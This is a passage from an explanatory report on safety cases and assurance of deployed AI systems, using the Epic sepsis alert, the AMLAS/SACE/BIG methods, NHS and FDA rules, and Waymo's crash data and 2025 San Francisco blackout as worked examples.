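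If a fifth of the patients developed sepsis, the same model would flag 120 patients correctly and 136 wrongly, so almost half of its alerts would be right. The model would be no better, but it would raise fewer false alarms because fewer patients would be free of sepsis.

The figures so far count each patient once, but the model scores patients every 15 minutes, so a 30-bed ward generates 2,880 scores a day. At Michigan, specificity for predictions about the next four hours was 96 per cent, and 4 per cent of 2,880 is about 115 scores over the threshold every day. Many would concern the same few patients, and a real ward will differ from the hospital's average. Still, Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours.

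Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient overstates the model's accuracy. For that count, they took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. When they assessed the scores hour by hour instead, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The other two studies found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for individual predictions over similar periods, so the 0.62 may partly reflect the untuned model and how Tuttle and colleagues averaged their results. The studies agree more closely on the number of false alarms.

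Hospitals often respond by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues estimate that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but not the proportion that are false. Muting is also dangerous. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

### From an alert to a treated patient

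However accurate the model is, a patient benefits only if the alert comes early enough, someone notices and believes it, and the treatment changes as a result.

The medians in the table above suggest that there is usually time to act, but lead times vary widely. Wong and colleagues also compared the alert with clinicians' first sign of suspicion, meaning an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis). At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, a quarter of the correct alerts came no more than about 36 minutes before that sign. In Oregon, a quarter of them gave no advance warning. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

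Whether staff notice and believe an alert depends on how earlier alerts turned out. A nurse who has assessed seven patients without finding sepsis may reasonably put off assessing the eighth. Neither of the silent studies could measure this effect, because nobody saw the alerts. Wong and colleagues did not report how staff responded to alerts.

There is less evidence about treatment and survival than about accuracy. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study of the Epic model has suggested better outcomes. Cull and colleagues compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower afterwards. But they identified cases from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and started recording milder cases, the death rate would have fallen without any improvement in treatment. A randomised trial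 by Tarabichi and colleagues, cited by Wong and colleagues, provides stronger evidence about speed. Patients in an emergency department received antibiotics sooner when an early-warning system notified doctors and pharmacists. The pharmacists' involvement may have been as important to that result as the system's score.

False alarms can also harm patients. A doctor who trusts the alert too much may give antibiotics to patients who don't need them, and a nurse assessing one of the 163 wrongly flagged patients is not looking after anyone else. A hospital that reports only the cases it caught would miss both problems.

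### AMLAS: evidence about the model

The York researchers who defended safety cases after the Nimrod inquiry have written methods meant to connect an AI model's test results to the harm it might cause. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe the most detailed of these, AMLAS, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They designed it mainly for models that, like the sepsis model, learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed while in use. Each of its six stages ends with a piece of argument in GSN, for which the guidance supplies a template.

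1. **Scoping.** The hospital and Epic state what the model has to do for patients to be safe, before anyone mentions an AUC. For example, the alert must identify patients with sepsis whom staff have not yet recognised, in time for a nurse to assess them and a doctor to start treatment. The evidence would be a list of hazards, a description of the ward and the people who receive alerts, and the level of risk that the hospital accepts. If nurses already screen every patient twice a day, the model can be less sensitive.
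2. **Safety requirements for the model.** Engineers and clinicians turn that statement into something measurable, such as "flags 80 per cent of untreated cases at least two hours before onset, with no more than five patients assessed for each case found". They also need requirements for robustness, for instance when a blood result is missing. The evidence is a review by clinicians, or a simulation, to establish that a model meeting these figures really would make patients safer.
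3. **Data.** The team collects three sets of records: one to build the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one that the developers never see. It must show that the records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For sepsis, the most important evidence would be a comparison of the labels with doctors' careful reading of patients' notes. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records this way, which is enough to catch a gross error in the method but not to measure its accuracy.
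4. **Learning.** The developers keep a log of their choices and the reasons for them, such as removing antibiotics from the inputs, and test each candidate model on the second set of records.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on the hidden records and try to make it fail. The results should cover difficult groups separately. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC for the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care.
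6. **Deployment.** The hospital connects the model to its own record system and tests the whole arrangement. The evidence would include a silent trial at that hospital, a test of what staff see when the laboratory feed stops, and records of how long they take to respond.

Epic's first version went wrong at the second stage. Predicting when clinicians will recognise sepsis is a measurable requirement, and the model may have met it quite well. But meeting it does little for a patient whose doctor has not recognised sepsis, and more data or a better algorithm could not have fixed this. A reviewer who had to approve the step from "treat patients sooner" to "predict this label" might have noticed the problem, although AMLAS can't guarantee it.

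The labels used to test a model can substantially change its measured accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model's measured errors fell by 30 per cent when three specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of by majority vote, because some of the original labels had been wrong. The choice of sepsis definition has a similar effect. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the same scores from the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions was used.

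In England, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* gives advice on using AMLAS. It warns that a high-performing model can still be unsafe, because an average can hide poor performance on rare conditions with few examples in the data. It also calls for clinicians to be involved from the first stage, because engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly on their own.

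### SACE and the BIG argument: the ward and the people in it

AMLAS is designed for use after somebody has found the hazards of the wider system. A companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers that work. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for systems that can make decisions without direct human control. The sepsis alert only advises, so SACE does not fit it perfectly, but the central questions still apply: is the system safe enough in the conditions it was designed for, and what happens outside them?

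For the alert, the intended conditions might be adult patients with a recent blood count in a hospital that has trained the model on its own records. In one hazardous scenario, which involves no fault in the model, a patient arrives with early sepsis but has no blood count for an hour and so gets no alert, and a busy doctor takes the lack of an alert as reassurance. The hospital could require the screen to show "no score yet" instead of a blank, and keep the usual nursing checks for every patient without a score. SACE calls the full set of such requirements and limits the "safe operating concept". The evidence would come from watching staff use the screen on ordinary shifts.

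Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, combine the two methods with a third, which covers ethics. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top of the argument concerns whether the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected. Beneath it comes the safety of the whole system, following SACE, and beneath that the safety of the model, following AMLAS. (A separate branch deals with general-purpose models.)

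A sepsis alert may treat some age groups unfairly. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a single threshold, the model caught 35 per cent of sepsis cases in patients under 34 but 67 per cent in those over 69. The 35 per cent figure is uncertain because the younger group had only 54 cases. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the younger group and nearly a third of the older one, so older patients were more likely to get tests and perhaps antibiotics they didn't need. Wong and colleagues found no differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis, but that doesn't settle whether the result is fair. A hospital could set a lower threshold for young adults, but it would then have to justify many more false alarms among them. It can record its decision and reasons in the BIG argument.

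Habli and colleagues also show how a hazard on the ward can lead to a change in the model. Their example is an experimental system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The system recommended a large change (more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute) in 35 per cent of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3 per cent of the same cases. The researchers changed the model's inputs and added a penalty to the quantity it tries to minimise during training:

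penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for small changes and grows for larger ones, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the share of large changes fell to 8 per cent. This is a good example of tracing a hazard to a line of code. But the researchers tested the system on past cases, and a dose closer to what clinicians gave is not necessarily right.

The BIG argument is still mainly a plan for how the parts should fit together. Habli and colleagues say case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed.

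### England's paired standards

Epic knew how it had built its first sepsis model and the hospitals knew their patients, but neither had to combine that knowledge in a document that someone else would check. England has two standards for this problem. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use them. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the vendor.

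Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents, mainly a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes an assurance scheme in which suppliers submit all three documents, and a central safety group must approve them before it authorises release. Under DCB0160, the hospital does similar work for its own wards.

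If an English hospital bought the sepsis alert, the manufacturer's log might include "unreliable score before the first blood count". The hospital would have to find out how often its own patients wait more than an hour for a blood count. It might also add "alert goes to a doctor who is in the operating theatre" to its own log, which the manufacturer couldn't have known. The hospital's safety case depends on the manufacturer's, so the hospital needs someone to read the manufacturer's report and check which of its assumptions are false on the wards.

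The two standards combine a checklist with a safety case. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* explains that each standard specifies what an organisation must do and lets the organisation decide how to do it.

According to Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard*, a council of clinical safety officers warned in January 2025 that healthcare organisations' past failure to comply with the standards could put patients at risk. The officers are well placed to know, but they also stand to gain from more attention to their work, so an independent audit would be stronger evidence.

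NHS England is revising both standards, partly to take account of AI and of systems that exchange data. It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, providers and safety officers between January and July 2025, and a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. In its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England promises practical support as well as new text, and the support may matter more for hospitals that already fail to comply.

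### Keeping the evidence valid after an update

When a hospital retrains the alert, its old test results describe a model it no longer uses. Because version 2 is trained locally, it is also a different model at each hospital. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A good result at Emory is therefore only indirect evidence that the alert works at other hospitals.

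The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise planned updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

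A plan has three parts. For a sepsis alert, they might look like this:

- Description of modifications: once a year, the manufacturer retrains the model on the hospital's most recent records. The inputs and the definition of sepsis stay the same.
- Modification protocol: the new model must catch at least as many cases as the old one on records that the developers have not seen, with no more false alarms, in every age group. It then runs silently for a month. If it fails either test, the hospital keeps the old model.
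- Impact assessment: the manufacturer explains how retraining could cause harm, for example by making an existing threshold too high, and how the protocol would detect this.

In terms of an assurance case, the FDA accepts an argument in advance about how the manufacturer will produce and test new versions. Each update then needs new evidence but not a new argument. This is more demanding than a promise to monitor the model, because the manufacturer sets the pass marks before it sees the results. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes is similar, but for much infrastructure software no outsider has to approve the plan.

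These plans apply only to software that the FDA reviews as a medical device, and it is disputed whether an alert inside a patient record needs that review. They also cover changes to the software but not changes in the hospital around it. If the laboratory starts taking 40 minutes longer to return blood counts, the alert gets worse even though nobody has changed the model. In its guidance, NHS Digital therefore asks for a safety requirement on data drift (a growing difference between the training data and current patients) and a clear agreement between manufacturer and hospital about who monitors the model and who manages changes.

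An alert that works can also make retraining harder. Suppose a nurse responds to an alert, a doctor gives antibiotics at once and the patient's organs never begin to fail. Under Sepsis-3 that patient did not have sepsis, so the alert is recorded as a false alarm, and retraining would teach the model to give similar patients lower scores. The new model could still pass every test in the protocol, because the test records would contain the same mistake. To prevent this, clinicians would have to review a sample of the patients who recovered after an alert and correct their labels before the data were used for retraining.

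## Waymo: an audited safety case, a crash record and a blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published far more about its results than anyone has about those of the sepsis alert. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and by September 2026 it was completing about 51,000 rides a day in California, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). It has described how it writes its safety case, had outside auditors examine its procedures, and released crash data for more than 271 million miles. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The crash data and audits had not shown that this could happen.

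### The method behind the safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), by Waymo's safety staff, explains how the company writes its safety case but does not reproduce the case. The safety case's top claim is that the ride-hailing service has an "absence of unreasonable risk". This claim covers the cars, dispatch, passenger support, roadside crews and remote assistance, a team that responds when a car requests guidance. Favarò and colleagues write that because Waymo runs an entire fleet, "a thorough assessment can only happen at the service level".

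They sort hazards into three kinds:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between two sensors.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- In-service operational hazards are the rest of what can go wrong when cars work in a complicated environment, such as a malicious stranger getting into one.

For each kind, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, each of which pairs a measure with the result required before the cars go into service. To find gaps in the criteria for driving behaviour, staff ask how severe the harm could be, whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one, and whether everything on the car is working. They also ask whether a criterion concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions, and whether it judges single events or overall rates.

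One test, for example, puts the software in situations where another road user does something surprising. The software has to respond at least as well as a model of a sober, attentive human driver across groups of scenarios. The test covers only a fully working car reacting to someone else's mistake, so Waymo needs other tests for conflicts that its own car starts and for cars with a broken sensor.

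For each criterion, the safety case claims that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows Waymo meets it. The first claim is useful because someone has to defend the pass mark, whereas the published branch of the UK airspace case had none. Waymo's staff write the argument in ordinary language in a table rather than in GSN. Besides context, argument and evidence, the table has columns for limitations and counter-arguments, which Favarò and colleagues added in response to Leveson's criticism about confirmation bias. The people who write the argument are independent of those who run the tests, but they and the reviewers all work for Waymo.

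Waymo's definition of a safety case comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. As Favarò and colleagues describe it, UL 4600 gives developers a minimum set of topics to consider and lets them choose how to write and structure the argument. A developer has to consider towing and maintenance, for instance, but also has to work out what would make them safe. The standard defines "acceptable" by the level of risk that the safety case itself sets, so the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the AI Act.

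### What the auditors checked

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. In auditing the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages its safety case.

According to Waymo, the auditors reviewed its policies on creating claims, identifying evidence and running the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied these policies consistently. The auditors compared their findings with a guide to assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and with ISO 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases. Waymo reports that its programme follows all the guidance in the AVSC document and satisfies the requirements of the ISO standard.

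For remote assistance, the auditors spent several days on site examining training and working practices. They compared these with another AVSC guide, which covers the situations where companies use remote assistance. Waymo reports that it conformed to this guide too.

TÜV SÜD therefore checked whether Waymo has good procedures and follows them, but not whether the top claim, that the service is free of unreasonable risk, is true. A bad argument can satisfy ISO 15026-2, and the AVSC guides come from the industry that TÜV SÜD was auditing. Favarò and colleagues warn that a well-made argument does not imply a good automated driving system.

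An audit of procedures is still useful. On the Nimrod, it would probably have exposed the open hazards and the unread reports, although Haddon-Cave also complained of auditors who neglected the substance. A passenger who hears that auditors have approved Waymo's safety case could easily assume that they approved its substance.

### Crashes per million miles

The crash data do address the substance. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

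| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, whereas average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

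Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human rate for crashes with any reported injury. They make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

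The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, separately compared Waymo with human drivers in 2026. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS must have counted crashes differently from Waymo, since its rate for Waymo is almost twice Waymo's own rate for injuries, but both comparisons favour Waymo. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical and complained that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

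Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars, so beating it does not mean beating a careful driver in a new car. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its service changes the status quo. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

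Hubbard points out that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so there is often nobody inside to injure. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by the same 82 per cent as injuries. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on few crashes. Waymo confirms severity from police reports, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" in this category. If two such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91 per cent instead of 95, which is still very large. The evidence seems strong that, on city streets like these, Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver.

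The evidence is weaker for other places and other kinds of harm. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A CNN investigation, which Maxwell (2026) summarises in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, neither of which is counted in a crash rate.

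### The rule of three

Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. The risk of one could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how large it could be.

Suppose crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is:

P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

Now find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

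e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would be less than 5 per cent likely. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, and they call the calculation the "rule of three". The table applies it to the three cities, with rates again per million miles.

| City | Miles with no serious crash | Upper bound | Human benchmark |
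|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in all three cities, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles than for Atlanta. The upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles but above the human rate in Atlanta. Average human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

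Deaths are rarer still. On American roads, there is a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death:

n = 3 ÷ (1 ÷ 100 million) = 300 million miles

Waymo's 271 million miles would therefore be too few even with a perfect record. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. Showing that the rate is half of one per 100 million would take 600 million miles with no deaths. The national rate is also only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. (A Bayesian calculation, which combines the driving record with earlier evidence, can sometimes justify confidence sooner.)

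The rule also assumes that the miles are alike, but Waymo pools miles from every version of its software and vehicles. A long record is therefore weaker evidence about this month's software than the total mileage suggests. The assumption that crashes are independent is also a problem, because some events affect hundreds of cars at once.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

One such event began with a fire at an electricity substation. It cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, as Fortune reported. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services in the state, asked Waymo what had happened. Waymo (2026) replied in a filing on 30 January, which gives this sequence:

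- From noon: Waymo detected some dark traffic signals, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- About 3 p.m.: it began to recall cars because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- About 5 p.m.: the number of cars asking remote assistance for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers took longer.
- About 5.55 p.m.: Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.
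- The next day: service resumed, except in places that still had no power.

The utility says the "significant outage" began at 1.09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. So the surge in requests came about two hours after the peak. Waymo does not explain the delay, but it was getting dark by then, which may have contributed.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to the remote assistance team to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The answer usually comes quickly, but that evening some cars waited at junctions while traffic built up around them. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

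Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining stops, of which there were fewer than 64. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved.

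Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops were not all at dark signals and do not measure its effect on traffic. It says some cars were stuck behind other vehicles, in congestion or at busy merges, or stopped because other people were driving erratically. It also says it cannot tell whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop. The shortage of remote staff may therefore have caused far fewer stops. But the commission also asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo gave no durations, so a car that blocked a junction for two minutes would count the same as one that blocked it for half an hour.

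Waymo first claimed that the stoppage data were confidential, then chose to release them. Without that release, outsiders would have had little more than videos and Waymo's earlier blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The post mentions a "backlog" of requests and more than 7,000 dark signals that the cars crossed successfully, but not the number of stops.

It is less clear whether the power cut also interfered with communications. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile service, and Waymo blamed some delays on the outage's "impact on local connectivity" in an early statement quoted in City AM's *Waymo’s Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch*. The filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention connectivity.

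### One event and a shared team

In a common-cause failure, one event makes several parts or safeguards fail together. The power cut produced hundreds of difficult junctions at once, and the cars' requests for help all went to the same remote assistance team. It also shut down some of the facilities where Waymo would normally send its cars, and may have weakened the connection between the cars and the team.

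Delays can grow quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten people answer requests from the cars, and each can handle one a minute. On an ordinary evening, six requests arrive each minute and the cars hardly wait. During a blackout, 15 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by five a minute. After four minutes, 20 cars are waiting and a new request waits two minutes for an answer. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the delay is ten minutes, even if the staff work perfectly throughout.

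Two problems could make the queue worse. Smith, a legal scholar, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Smith also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move until another one does.

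Average response times give little warning of this, because answers stay fast until demand gets close to what the team can handle. Crash rates give even less. Waymo's earlier data, up to December 2025, cover the day of the blackout and show 92 per cent fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, but include no measure of stoppages. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it would leave out a crash in which a driver swerved around a stationary Waymo and hit a cyclist.

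Counting miles is also the wrong way to measure experience of emergencies. Thousands of cars can drive for months without a city-wide power cut, and those miles are no evidence of how the fleet would handle one. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages. Suppose there had been ten of these, all without a failure. If p is the probability of failure in each outage, the same reasoning as before gives (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so the upper bound on p is 26 per cent. Even this bound assumes that the next outage would be no larger than the previous ten.

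Waymo's summary of the remote assistance audit mentions training and working practices, but no test of how many requests the team could answer at once. Even a very well-trained team that follows every procedure can be too small for the busiest hour in years.

Waymo's method for writing a safety case can cover this hazard. It applies to the whole service, including remote assistance, and the context for each argument includes the intended fleet size. Before approving a release, Waymo also assesses whether its organisation can respond to events in real time. But Favarò and colleagues take most of their examples from driving behaviour, and outsiders cannot tell what the actual safety case assumed about remote assistance in an emergency.

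One likely explanation is that an old assumption no longer held. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and was adapting them to its current scale after the blackout. By then it had more than 2,500 vehicles across all its cities, according to Carrier Management (2025). Even if a car is safer when it waits for a person, hundreds of cars waiting at once can make a city less safe. If the safety case had specified the fleet size for which the rule was acceptable, growth beyond that size would have prompted a review.

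### The missing claim

A safety case that dealt with this hazard might include the following branch. The figures are illustrative, and Waymo would have to justify its own.

- Claim: if traffic signals fail across half of San Francisco, fewer than one Waymo in 200 blocks a junction or traffic lane for more than two minutes.
- Context: up to 1,000 cars in the city, the smallest remote assistance shift on the rota, poor mobile coverage and no power at the depots.
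- Argument: the team can answer requests quickly enough, or a car that gets no answer clears the road by itself. If neither is true, Waymo withdraws the fleet before a long queue forms.
- Evidence: a load test of the remote assistance team, trials of cars that lose their connection, and a timed exercise in withdrawing the fleet.
- Assumption: the same event does not disable the remote assistance centre.

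In the load test, Waymo could replay the requests from 20 December through a simulator to real staff, without telling them beforehand. It would then raise the number of requests until a wait exceeded two minutes, to find how many the team can handle. The simulator would need to include traffic, so that waiting cars could block others. Engineers should look at the longest waits as well as the average, and at how often hurried staff tell a car to go when it isn't safe. Waymo would repeat the test whenever the fleet grew by a set amount.

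How many remote staff Waymo needs depends on what a car does when none of them answers. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, meaning that it handles all the driving in its intended conditions without relying on a person to step in. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. If every car could move out of the way without an answer, a shortage of remote staff would do little more than inconvenience passengers. Evidence that cars can do this would probably be worth more than a larger team, since it would also apply if all communications failed.

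Since the blackout, Waymo has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. It can also now mark a region as having a power cut, so that the cars have more information and request fewer confirmations. The company has promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for emergency workers.

Both changes respond sensibly to what went wrong, but the second needs its own evidence. With fewer confirmations, more cars cross dark junctions without a person checking. If the 7,000 successful crossings involved no crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about one per 2,300 crossings. That isn't very reassuring when the fleet can make thousands of crossings in a day, and a person presumably confirmed some of the 7,000. Waymo would also need to show what happens if someone marks the wrong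 region, because that mistake would affect every car there.

### What regulators should ask for

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, called the blackout an "operational management failure". He told Fortune that it didn't look like a fault in the cars' software. Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

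According to Waymo's timeline, that would have meant stopping nearly an hour earlier. It would probably have reduced the congestion, but the cars would still have had to get off the road, and some of Waymo's facilities had no power. Stopping earlier would also have made rides harder to find for people who needed one because the trains had stopped. The decision would be easier if Waymo had set a threshold beforehand for starting to withdraw cars, such as a maximum waiting time for remote assistance.

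Koopman worries most about earthquakes, which could block roads and cut communications while ambulances and fire engines try to get through. He told Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

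Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. It said the cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements. In the same filing, it opposed a requirement to disclose later changes to its operational design domain publicly to the commission, partly because another state agency already publishes a description of that domain.

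Waymo's position has some merit. The company found a cause and introduced a remedy within weeks, probably faster than a regulator could have written a rule. If its crash figures are right, rules that kept its cars off the road could lead to more injuries. City AM reported that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, saw the blackout as the kind of unexpected problem that engineers keep encountering even after they think they have solved most of them.

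But Waymo had anticipated power cuts, since it had already programmed its cars to handle dark traffic signals. Cummings told Axios that this was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had also reported dozens of stalled robotaxis, from Waymo and others, before the state approved the commercial service in 2023. Someone could have foreseen the problem by multiplying the number of stalls by the size of the fleet. Koopman's proposal therefore seems reasonable, especially if regulators ask for evidence about emergencies in general, since the next one may not involve traffic signals.

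Two later incidents in San Francisco did not. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service in the city again, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether a shortage of remote staff contributed to either incident, but marking a region as having a power cut would not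 have prevented them.

No regulator appears to have published a formal finding on the blackout. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles did order Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", but the company linked the order to its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is not evidence that the cars could handle a freeway construction zone.

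## The UN regulation on automated driving: a safety case required by law

In the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without federal approval of its safety case. Authorities in many other countries would have to assess the safety case first under rules adopted on 24 June 2026 by WP.29, the United Nations forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. Many of WP.29's older rules cover parts that an engineer can measure, such as brakes and headlamps. An automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is on, is harder to test this way. A Japanese delegate explained at WP.29's March session that the new rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

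### One set of requirements, two treaties

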